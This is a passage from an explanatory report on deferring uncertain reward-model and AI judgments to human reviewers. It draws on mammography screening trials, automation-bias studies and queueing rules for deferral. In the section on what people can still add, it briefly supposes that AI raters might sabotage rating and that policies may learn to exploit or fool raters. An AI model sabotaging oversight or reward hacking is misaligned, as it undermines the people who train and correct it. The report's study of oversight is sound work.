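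| Gain from routing | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

The task probably explains much of the difference. When Xu, Dahmani and colleagues looked only at questions that required a web search, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as at Google DeepMind. This was only three more correct answers out of 180, but in the follow-up, the best rule also raised accuracy on 240 such questions, from 81.2% to 86.2% with Sonnet.

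Anyone with web access and some time can check a fact, but extra time does not give a typical online rater a chemist's expertise. Fact-checking also had only two possible verdicts, so an AI with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.62 or less was not much better than chance, and people did not need to be very accurate to improve on it.

Calibration is also part of the explanation, but routing depends more on how well the confidence scores rank the cases. The fact-checker's confidence was well calibrated and separated easy sentences from hard ones. In the follow-up, adjusting the confidence scores brought them closer to the AI's actual accuracy but did not necessarily make them better at identifying errors.

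The practised fact-checkers showed that rater skill matters. They also judged the same kind of sentence dozens of times, while people in the study of varied tasks answered about 18 questions each. But more skilled raters alone would not have solved the problem. People in the follow-up were only 2.8 points less accurate than Sonnet, and the routers still captured very little of the available gain.

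The number of votes explains less of the gain, because using one unassisted rater for each uncertain sentence would also have improved the AI's accuracy. In the fact-checking study's second wave, individual unassisted raters were right on 67.3% of the uncertain sentences, 6.8 points more than the AI. These sentences made up 14.6% of the total, so using one rater for each would have raised the AI's overall accuracy by 1.0 point, and taking more votes increased that gain.

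Unequal numbers of votes can bias a comparison. At one stage, Shi and colleagues had about seven unassisted answers per question on one dataset but only three assisted ones. Having more answers improved the unassisted majority votes, which made assistance look harmful when it was not. They fixed this by discarding the older answers. A team that compares reviewers with and without AI help should use the same number of votes for both.

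Chance may account for some of the remaining difference. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,500 questions to detect a gain as large as the one at Google DeepMind, but only 952 remained after they set the thresholds. The study gives little reason to expect large gains from routing on varied tasks, but it cannot rule out modest ones.

These results support testing each type of prompt separately and sending a reward model's uncertain cases to people only for the types on which people do better than the model.

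### How much people can still add

As AI raters improve, people may outperform them on fewer cases. Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved anyway. AI ability is uneven, so a model that is better than people overall may still fail on particular problems. People may not share the weaknesses that a policy learns to exploit in an AI rater. AI raters might also one day sabotage the rating process, and societies have far more experience deciding when to trust people and guarding against those who abuse that trust.

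The follow-up gives some evidence that people make different mistakes from AI raters. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's. Human majorities corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were less accurate overall than either model. A perfect router would therefore gain more from adding people to Sonnet than from adding Gemini. A policy might also learn to fool people, but none of these studies tested whether people make reward hacking harder, because none trained a policy against the raters.

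The first argument against relying on people is that the choice of tasks favored them. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which an AI scored below 70%, and most often rejected a task because AI already did it almost perfectly. The 12.7% of questions that only people got right therefore overstates what people could add across all tasks. On the factual questions that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues left out, people scored 81.7% and the AI scored 98.3%, so even a perfect reviewer could have added only 1.7 points.

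The gain from routing also shrinks as the AI improves. On the follow-up's web-search questions, people raised Sonnet's accuracy by up to 5 points. Gemini alone was right on 89.2% of the same questions, and the best rule for routing to unassisted people raised that to only 89.6%. A better fact-checker that stayed well calibrated would still be wrong on about 40% of the sentences where its confidence was near 0.6, but there would be fewer of those sentences, and people might find them harder. If their share fell by half and people kept the same advantage over the AI, the gain in Google DeepMind's test would drop from 1.6 points to 0.8.

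Questions of value may be different. Jain and colleagues argue that people will always judge human preferences more accurately than AI, because those preferences define the right answer. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues made a similar argument about values in a post about the same research. A commenter objected that people's answers vary with the context and wording of the question. Bridgers and colleagues replied that people can misjudge their own values, especially under time pressure, but that an AI action can't match human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. They suggested that people might deliberate together, with AI help, before giving a verdict.

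The commenter was not convinced. A sufficiently capable AI could predict a committee's verdict, and if the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet. Real committees are also easier to manipulate than predicted ones.

This objection would remove much of the need for routing, but only if the predictions are accurate, which someone would have to check against real verdicts. They would have to repeat the check because people's values can change. Each check could use a random sample, which would take far fewer reviewers than sending people every uncertain case.

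## The MASAI trial: sorting mammograms to reduce reading work

Unlike the tests of CoDoC, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used a router in a working Swedish screening programme. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. In the AI-supported group, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. At least one radiologist read every examination, so coverage was zero. The trial provides evidence about routing in a clinic, but it did not involve training a policy.

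### One reader or two

In the control arm, two radiologists read each examination, as is normal in Sweden, and the second could see the first one's assessment. No AI analysed these images. In both arms, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together.

In the other arm, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules.

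| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | no |
| 8–9 | one | yes |
| 10 | two | yes |

Radiologists saw the risk score for every examination. If the system had marked the images, they read them first without the marks and then with the marks. The system also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

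The scores were meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each level, but only 7% scored 10, so 92% had a single reader. Counting readings at consensus meetings, the AI arm needed 44.3% fewer readings than the control arm among the first 80,000 women (46,345 versus 83,231). The reduction for the whole trial was 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

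Lång and colleagues counted readings but did not measure reading time. They estimate that the reduction would save 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming a rate of 50 examinations an hour. The true saving could be smaller if examinations with marks take longer to read.

### Risk and uncertainty

MASAI routed examinations by the estimated risk of cancer, not by how unsure the AI was. For a rare disease, the two overlap. Of the 490 examinations flagged as highest risk, only 136 (28%) led to a cancer diagnosis. If uncertainty means closeness to a 50% chance of cancer, this group was far more uncertain than the examinations scoring 1 to 7, where radiologists found cancer in 0.02%.

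The following invented examples show where the two rules differ. Here the uncertainty router uses disagreement among several models.

| Examination | Average estimated chance of cancer | Do the models agree? | Second reader, by risk | Second reader, by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious tumour | 97% | yes | yes | no |
| Faint specks | 30% | no | yes | yes |
| Odd image from an unfamiliar scanner | 1% | no | no | yes |
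| Ordinary image | 0.02% | yes | no | no |

A risk router suits screening because a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary second reading. Its weakness is unusual images, whose low risk estimates may be wrong. A similar router for a reward model might send every answer about drug doses to a reviewer, even when the reward model's uncertainty was low, but fail to send an unfamiliar kind of answer that it had rated low-risk.

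Some screening systems do route by confidence. Vara (2026), which develops screening software, describes decision referral, in which the AI handles examinations it is very confident about and radiologists read the harder ones. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that in a test on stored examinations, decision referral had a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.4%. The average unaided radiologist had 87.2% and 93.4%, and the AI alone had 84.6% and 91.3%. Decision referral therefore beat both, but the test did not include a comparison with double reading.

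### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

The main outcome in MASAI was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Counting only the cancers found at screening could be misleading, because a system might find many slow-growing cancers that would never have caused illness and still miss the dangerous ones.

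Interval cancers show what a screening programme missed, including among women whose examinations had only one reader. Doctors discover these errors because the women become ill or have further tests. In RLHF, an error in an unreviewed judgment may never be found without random checks.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits a change whose main benefit is less work. The margin was 20% more interval cancers, so the AI arm would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its interval cancer rate to the control arm's lay below 1.2. The researchers also checked safety after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if the detection rate in the AI arm was only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control arm.

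Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
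| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The AI arm had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control arm 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. The underlying counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just under the limit of 1.2, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction was not statistically significant, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out. The true effect could range from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The AI arm also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, but chance could explain that difference too.

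The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI arm found 76 more cancers at screening but had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomly assigned groups of almost equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet the AI arm recorded 65 more in total. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused illness. If the AI arm had recorded the same total as the control arm, 355, and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 77%, and the improvement would have been a little under half of the one reported.

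In the interim results, screening found 60 in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue) in the AI arm and 38 in the control arm. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous. Lång and colleagues expect later screening rounds to help show whether the extra cases were worth finding, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find next time.

### Sorting and marks arrived together

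In the AI arm, unlike the control arm, most examinations had one reader instead of two, radiologists saw risk scores and marks, and they had instructions to recall most women in the top 1%. Randomisation therefore shows the combined effect of these differences but not the effect of each one.

The most likely explanation is that routing reduced the reading work and the other changes increased cancer detection. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so removing second readers should, if anything, have lowered detection. In the interim results, 208 of the AI arm's 244 cancers were in examinations that scored 10, which had two readers, as they would have had in the control arm.

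A Korean study, AI-STREAM, also suggests that AI assistance can raise detection without routing. In a programme where one radiologist reads each examination, radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, with no significant difference in recalls. But AI-STREAM did not randomise women, and routing may still have helped in MASAI by leaving radiologists more time or making them more alert to high-risk examinations. Separating the effects would require a trial with four arms: routing alone, AI assistance alone, both and neither.

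MASAI also used one reading centre, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. A programme with less experienced radiologists might get worse results from single reading.

### Leaving low-risk examinations unread

Most of the remaining reading in MASAI turned up very few cancers. Among examinations scoring 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 for each cancer they found, compared with 212 for scores of 8 and 9, and 14 for a score of 10. The interim counts give a rough idea of what would have happened if nobody had read the lower-scoring examinations.

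| Examinations left unread | Coverage | Readings saved, compared with the control arm | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual trial) | 0% | 44% | 244 |
| Scores 1–7 | 76% | 81% | 238 |
| Scores 1–9 | 92% | 89% | 208 |

Leaving mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 unread would reduce the number of readings by another 37 percentage points, relative to the control arm, and miss six cancers. Also leaving scores of 8 and 9 unread would reduce it by only 8 more points and miss another 30 cancers. Even then, the AI arm would have found slightly more cancers than the control arm, which found 203.

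These figures are probably too favourable to the AI. They count only cancers that radiologists found, and radiologists who could see a low score may have missed others. Of the 440 recalls after a single reading, 114 followed symptoms that women reported, such as a lump. Those symptoms would not affect a score based only on images, so a programme that left examinations unread would need another way to pick them up.

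In *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*, Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2024) simulated a system of this kind, with funding from its developer, Whiterabbit.ai. Their model estimates the chance of cancer from the mammogram, the woman's age and, where available, her previous mammogram and assessments. They used validation data to choose a threshold meant to catch 99% of cancers. The simulation cleared every examination below the threshold and used the radiologists' original decisions for the rest.

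They tested it on 14,831 stored examinations from two institutions in the US and one in the UK. The test sets contained more cancers than usual, so the percentages below are adjusted to match a normal screening population.

| Dataset | Examinations cleared | Fewer false-positive recalls | Fewer biopsies of harmless tissue | Cancers lost, of those radiologists had found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 1 | 41.6% | 31.1% | 7.4% | 0 of 95 |
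| US 2 | 19.5% | 11.9% | 6.5% | 0 of 322 |
| UK | 36.8% | 17.1% | 5.9% | 2 of 552 |

The reduction in biopsies in the second American dataset was not statistically significant.

Clearing examinations automatically can prevent false alarms, because radiologists never see the examinations of some healthy women they would have recalled. MASAI had no such reduction in false alarms. Automatic clearing also means that no radiologist can correct the system when it clears a cancer. Losing none of 95 cancers is still compatible with a true loss of about 3%.

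Clearing a larger share of examinations can reduce sensitivity. Pedemonte and colleagues list five earlier systems, four of which cleared between 17% and 34% of examinations with a sensitivity of about 98% or 99%. The fifth cleared 60%, but with a sensitivity of only 80.1%. The systems differed in their data as well as their thresholds, so these figures do not form a single trade-off curve.

In the Spanish trial led by Elías-Cabot, AI cleared about two-thirds of examinations, but further tests offset part of the reading work saved. For every 1,000 women, the AI strategy found one more cancer and recalled about seven more women, according to figures from AuntMinnie. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, detection and recalls stayed stable while reading work fell by 65.5%.

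### Thresholds that need resetting

Pedemonte and colleagues used the same target sensitivity everywhere, but the share of examinations the system cleared in one American dataset was less than half the share it cleared in the other. The system did better on a scanner model with 4,867 cancers in the development data than on one with 1,294. The researchers suggest each site and scanner may need its own threshold.

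Google had a similar problem when it ran its mammography AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In a simulation on older examinations, replacing the second reader with the AI had cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%.

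Software updates can change a router too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the AI used in MASAI on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). The update therefore helped the AI pick out cancers that radiologists already found, but not the ones they had missed.

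### Sending cases to a better test

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes another British study, GEMINI, which used AI to add reviews. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion, and a third settled any disagreement. If the final decision was not to recall the woman but the AI favoured recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram again with the suspicious areas marked. Reviewing these disagreements can catch people's mistakes, but it increases the reading work and cannot catch cancers that both the radiologists and the AI miss.

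England launched a much larger trial in November 2026. It is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and will assess whether AI tools improve early detection, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Reading a mammogram again cannot reveal a cancer that does not show on it, but an MRI scan might. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, reported in December 2026, tested additional MRI scans in women whose mammograms were clear but whom an AI rated as high-risk. Women who had the scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than those who did not, according to Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*.

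## How AI suggestions and pre-sorted cases change reviewers' decisions

Radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's risk score as they read, so the AI may have changed their decisions as well as their workload. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how much wrong suggestions affect such decisions. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides what doctors do next. Each mammogram appeared beside a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

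| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists had read mammograms for five months on average. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, they typically rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2.

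Nobody in the experiment read without suggestions, so the gap between the two columns does not measure the harm. If the inexperienced group would have been right 60% of the time unaided, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right ones raised it by about 20. The AI was also simulated, and few hospitals would keep using software that was wrong on 30% of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs confirming, not as proof of harm.

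The high error rate is less of a drawback for research on deferral, because a router is meant to pick out cases the model often gets wrong.

### Comparisons with unaided reading

In a British experiment reported in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with real AI software. On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed they also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images (0.44, down from 0.47).

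The readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI on 14 healthy women for whom the software raised a false alarm. A low suspicion score may have reassured the readers even though it came with a mark. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software marked areas of a normal mammogram with scores of 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that image unaided, but only two did with AI. However, everyone read unaided first, so practice or a general change in caution may explain part of both results.

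Human opinions can mislead reviewers too. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader saw a first opinion that came from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI as they were if it came from a person. A team that hides the reward model's judgment should therefore also hide earlier reviewers' judgments.

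### Who follows the AI

AI suggestions swayed inexperienced radiologists most easily in a German study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that can burst. Each radiologist read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with AI marks and once without. Ten of the scans had at least one false AI finding.

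| Experience | Certain that the falsely marked vessel was normal, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

With AI, the inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these false findings, up from 9 without it. But AI raised their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Each group had only three readers, so the differences between groups could partly reflect individual habits.

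Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding even if they did not believe it. Reviewers of reward judgments might likewise go along with the AI if they had to defend every disagreement.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast cases. For each case, the residents read a text description instead of viewing images, and saw an AI estimate of the cancer risk that was either right or wrong. They chose a BI-RADS category and a management plan, such as a biopsy or annual screening.

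| Residents | Decision | Correct with a right estimate | Correct with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | Category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage | Management plan | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | Category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced | Management plan | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues show that an AI can affect two parts of one judgment to different degrees. They also suggest that trainees may classify a finding correctly and still let the AI change their plan, but their results do not establish this, because they scored the two decisions separately and early-stage residents' category accuracy fell too. In malignant cases with a correct AI estimate, these residents chose the correct plan 92% of the time but the correct category only 44% of the time, so many must have chosen the right plan with the wrong category. For reward judgments, a team should measure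 the AI's effect on the verdict that enters training, since a reviewer might describe a response's flaw correctly and still prefer that response.

### Suggestions in labelling work

AI suggestions strongly affect subjective labels, where there is no answer key to reveal the influence. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to tag quotations from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quotation. A majority of the five applied 40% of GPT-4's suggested tags when the suggestions were hidden, and 81% to 87%, depending on the format, when they were shown. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did little to reduce the effect.

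The suggestions also made the annotators look more reliable. In one version, which highlighted the suggested tags in advance, full agreement among the five annotators rose from 8% to 38%. High agreement among assisted reviewers may therefore mean only that they saw the same suggestion.

Labels made with a model's suggestions also make that model look more accurate than it is. Measured against human labels on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.47 when annotators worked unaided and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions. A team that calibrated a router with assisted labels would overestimate the reward model's accuracy, and the router would send too few judgments to human reviewers. Assisted annotators were also no faster than unaided ones.

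In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on a factual task. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This half accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, so its overall accuracy was about the same as the other half's (68%, compared with 66%). A form that asks reviewers for an explanation only when they disagree with the AI could have a similar effect. Asking for the same amount of work after either verdict would avoid it.

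A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no clear difference. Attitudes mattered more, as people sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. The kind of error mattered most, as annotators caught 82% of errors such as mistyped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the labelling rules. Deferred comparisons are likely to contain more errors of the second kind.

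### Lists rich in positive cases

Sorting cases can change reviewers' decisions even when they see no AI suggestion. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, compiled mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Radiologists had first read these images during routine screening, where cancer is rare. The study's radiologists read them as one list without knowing the proportion of cancers, then read them again with AI support six weeks later.

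| Reading | Cancers found, of 379 | Healthy women recalled, of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| Study, without AI | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |
| Study, with AI | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. This is an inference, because the original readers were different people who also had information about previous biopsies and symptoms, and their recalls affected real women.

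A shift of this kind can be reasonable. By Bayes' rule,

odds of cancer after seeing a sign = odds before × how many times more common the sign is in women with cancer

Suppose a sign on a mammogram is 20 times more common in women with cancer than in women without it. If 0.5% of the women on a list have cancer, a woman with the sign has a 9% chance of having it. If 1 in 14 has cancer, roughly the rate in MASAI's highest-risk group, the chance is 61%, and if half do, it is 95%. The same image therefore justifies different decisions on different lists. Readers make mistakes when they misjudge the share of cancers on a list, or keep their old threshold after the router changes that share.

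Ordinary sorting changes the mix of cases much less than this study did. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half of all screening cases would only double the prevalence of cancer, from about 0.4% to 0.8%. He noted that readers miss more cancers as prevalence falls. The same effect could weaken the random checks that a deferral system needs. Errors are rare among the judgments left to the reward model, and reviewers who expect to find none may overlook some.

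Pre-sorting cases should influence reviewers less when they choose the better of two responses. If the system shuffles the order, the better response is equally likely to appear first or second, however the router selected the pair. Pre-sorting is more likely to influence reviewers when they answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response is harmful, or decide whether to overturn a verdict they can see.

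The AI in the mammogram study had a threshold suited to ordinary screening, and it moved the radiologists' recall rates back towards ordinary levels. Its influence was strongest on borderline cases. When the more experienced reader had given an image a suspicion score of 3 out of 5, 48% of the decisions to flag it were reversed. Such reversals were rare at higher scores. Some would have happened without the AI, since readers are not perfectly consistent over six weeks. Still, a router based on uncertainty sends reviewers mostly borderline cases, where AI suggestions may influence them most.

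### Telling reviewers that the AI has deferred

Telling reviewers that the AI was unsure may also affect their decisions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking 198 people whether each of 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80, and its own answer was right for half of them. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from published averages.

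| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% correct | about 56% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred helped, perhaps because they concentrated harder on photographs they expected to be difficult. Showing them the AI's prediction did harm. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so correct predictions changed fewer answers.

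From those two effects, it is possible to estimate when showing a prediction would pay:

net effect = AI's accuracy × 5.1 − (1 − AI's accuracy) × 8.7

The result is positive only if the AI is right on more than 63% of deferred cases. It was right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred photographs, and the reward model in the opening worked example was right on 60% of its uncertain pairs. The break-even point would differ for other tasks, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other datasets or for experts.

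Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a less welcome effect in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 doctors and other clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI predicted each condition separately. For one group of clinicians, the system hid the AI's wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The results below are for the conditions on which the system would hide a prediction.

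| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The effect appeared mainly among those who had never used AI in their practice. All the clinicians did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may also have contributed.

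The two studies differ in what participants could still see when a prediction was hidden. In the Serengeti study, they had no AI output to interpret, whereas the clinicians could still see the AI's predictions for other diseases. Comparing two responses without any AI output is closer to the Serengeti study. If an AI filled in scores for accuracy and tone but left safety blank, reviewers might assume that the response was safe.

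Because a deferral message can change decisions, both results also cast doubt on tests that reuse old human decisions, as those of CoDoC did.

### Countermeasures

Hiding the AI's verdict has the best support, from the results on Serengeti photographs and in part from those on clinicians. The fact-checking raters at Google DeepMind likewise did worse on the AI's errors when they saw its reasoning and verdict. The follow-up by Shi and colleagues provides some evidence from preference labelling, since it included questions about which of two replies people prefer, but its finding that suggestions made people correct fewer AI errors is an average over many kinds of task. Hiding a reward model's verdict does little harm because a score contains no evidence a reviewer could use, but hiding useful evidence, such as search results, could do more.

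RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that Dratsch and colleagues propose other safeguards, including showing the AI's confidence, explaining its reasoning and making users feel accountable. They did not test these safeguards, and a confidence score did not prevent over-reliance among the fact-checkers. Training may not be enough either. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong AI advice still misled physicians who had learned about AI's limits.

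A common recommendation is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the cheapest protection available, but that is a breast radiologist's opinion, not a test result. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents rated mammograms, then saw the AI's output and could revise their ratings. Some revised because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. Judging first therefore doesn't stop people from deferring to the AI afterwards. It does preserve their unaided judgment, which a team could use for training while treating any revision as separate information. The benefit for preference labels is inferred from medicine.

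Mixing in ordinary cases should keep reviewers' expectations closer to normal, though this too is inferred from the studies of prevalence. In the worked example, the reward model was wrong on 40% of the 200 deferred pairs and 10% of the rest. Lowering the error rate in the reviewers' list to 25% would require adding 200 ordinary pairs, which doubles the reviewers' work. Those ordinary pairs can also serve as the random check on judgments the reward model kept.

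Cases with known answers can show whether reviewers are following the AI, provided the cases are hard enough. Schroeder and colleagues checked annotators with quotations on which nearly all earlier annotators had agreed. Annotators failed about 12% of these checks, and seeing AI suggestions did not significantly change that rate, although the suggestions greatly changed their other labels. Easy checks therefore miss deference to the AI, even though they catch inattention. If reviewers see suggestions, a better check is a case with a clear answer and a wrong suggestion.

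Preference labels often have no single right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which examines how to assess and motivate preference annotators, describes the usual assumption that each label is a random draw from a population's opinions. A pair of responses can therefore have a known answer only if almost everyone prefers the same response or if one response contains a checkable error.

For the remaining pairs, a team can check whether reviewers are consistent. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested preference annotators and found that they did not notice when researchers had swapped their recorded choices. Reward models trained on such unstable labels showed no visible change on standard measures. The paper recommends consistency checks and asking annotators to state their criteria before they choose. A team could show reviewers some of the same pairs again a few days later, in the opposite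 order and without the earlier verdict. It could then give less weight in training to the kinds of comparison on which reviewers often change their minds.

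## Limited reviewers: queues, fatigue and missing feedback

Repeat reviews, test cases and second opinions all take reviewers' time, and deferral alone takes a lot of it. In the largest routed run by Xu and colleagues, 21,363 comparisons went to an AI judge. Human raters in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study judged 25.2 sentences an hour. Neither study combines these figures, but if people judged the comparisons at that rate, they would need roughly 850 hours with one rating per comparison, or 4,660 hours with 5.5 ratings each, the average in the fact-checking study. Twenty people working eight hours a day would take about 29 days to complete the 4,660 hours.

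The two tasks are only roughly comparable. The fact-checkers judged one sentence at a time using a web search, whereas a reviewer of comparisons has to read a prompt and two whole responses. The fact-checkers' average speed also includes easy sentences, while a router mostly sends difficult cases. But each prompt in the training run had four responses, so a reviewer who had already compared two of them could judge another more quickly.

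The work also arrives in bursts, one for each training batch. With a fixed threshold, reviewers may have a long backlog after one batch and little to do after another.

### Deferral as joining a queue

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) treat deferral as joining a queue. In each round, a case arrives with a language model's answer and a confidence level. The system either accepts the answer or sends the case to experts, who may already have other cases waiting. It incurs a penalty for every wrong answer it accepts, every review, and every round a case spends in the queue.

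The best rule comes from comparing the total expected cost of each choice:

cost of accepting = price of an error × chance of error + future costs with the present queue

cost of deferring = price of a review + future costs with one more case in the queue

Deferring is therefore cheaper when

price of an error × chance of error > price of a review + extra future costs from the longer queue

The last term is the penalty for delay. It is zero if experts can review every case immediately, and the threshold then stays fixed, as in Chow's rule.

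Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.2 for a review and 0.02 per case for each round of waiting. The reviewers finish one case every two rounds on average. If b cases are already waiting, a new one spends an average of 2b + 1 rounds in the queue after the round in which it arrives. The expected penalty for deferring it is 0.2 + 0.02 × (2b + 1).

| Cases already waiting | Average wait | Defer if the chance of error is above |
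|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 round | 22% |
| 2 | 5 rounds | 30% |
| 5 | 11 rounds | 42% |
| 10 | 21 rounds | 62% |

A comparison with a 40% chance of error, the rate for uncertain pairs in the opening worked example, would go to review with four cases waiting but not with five.

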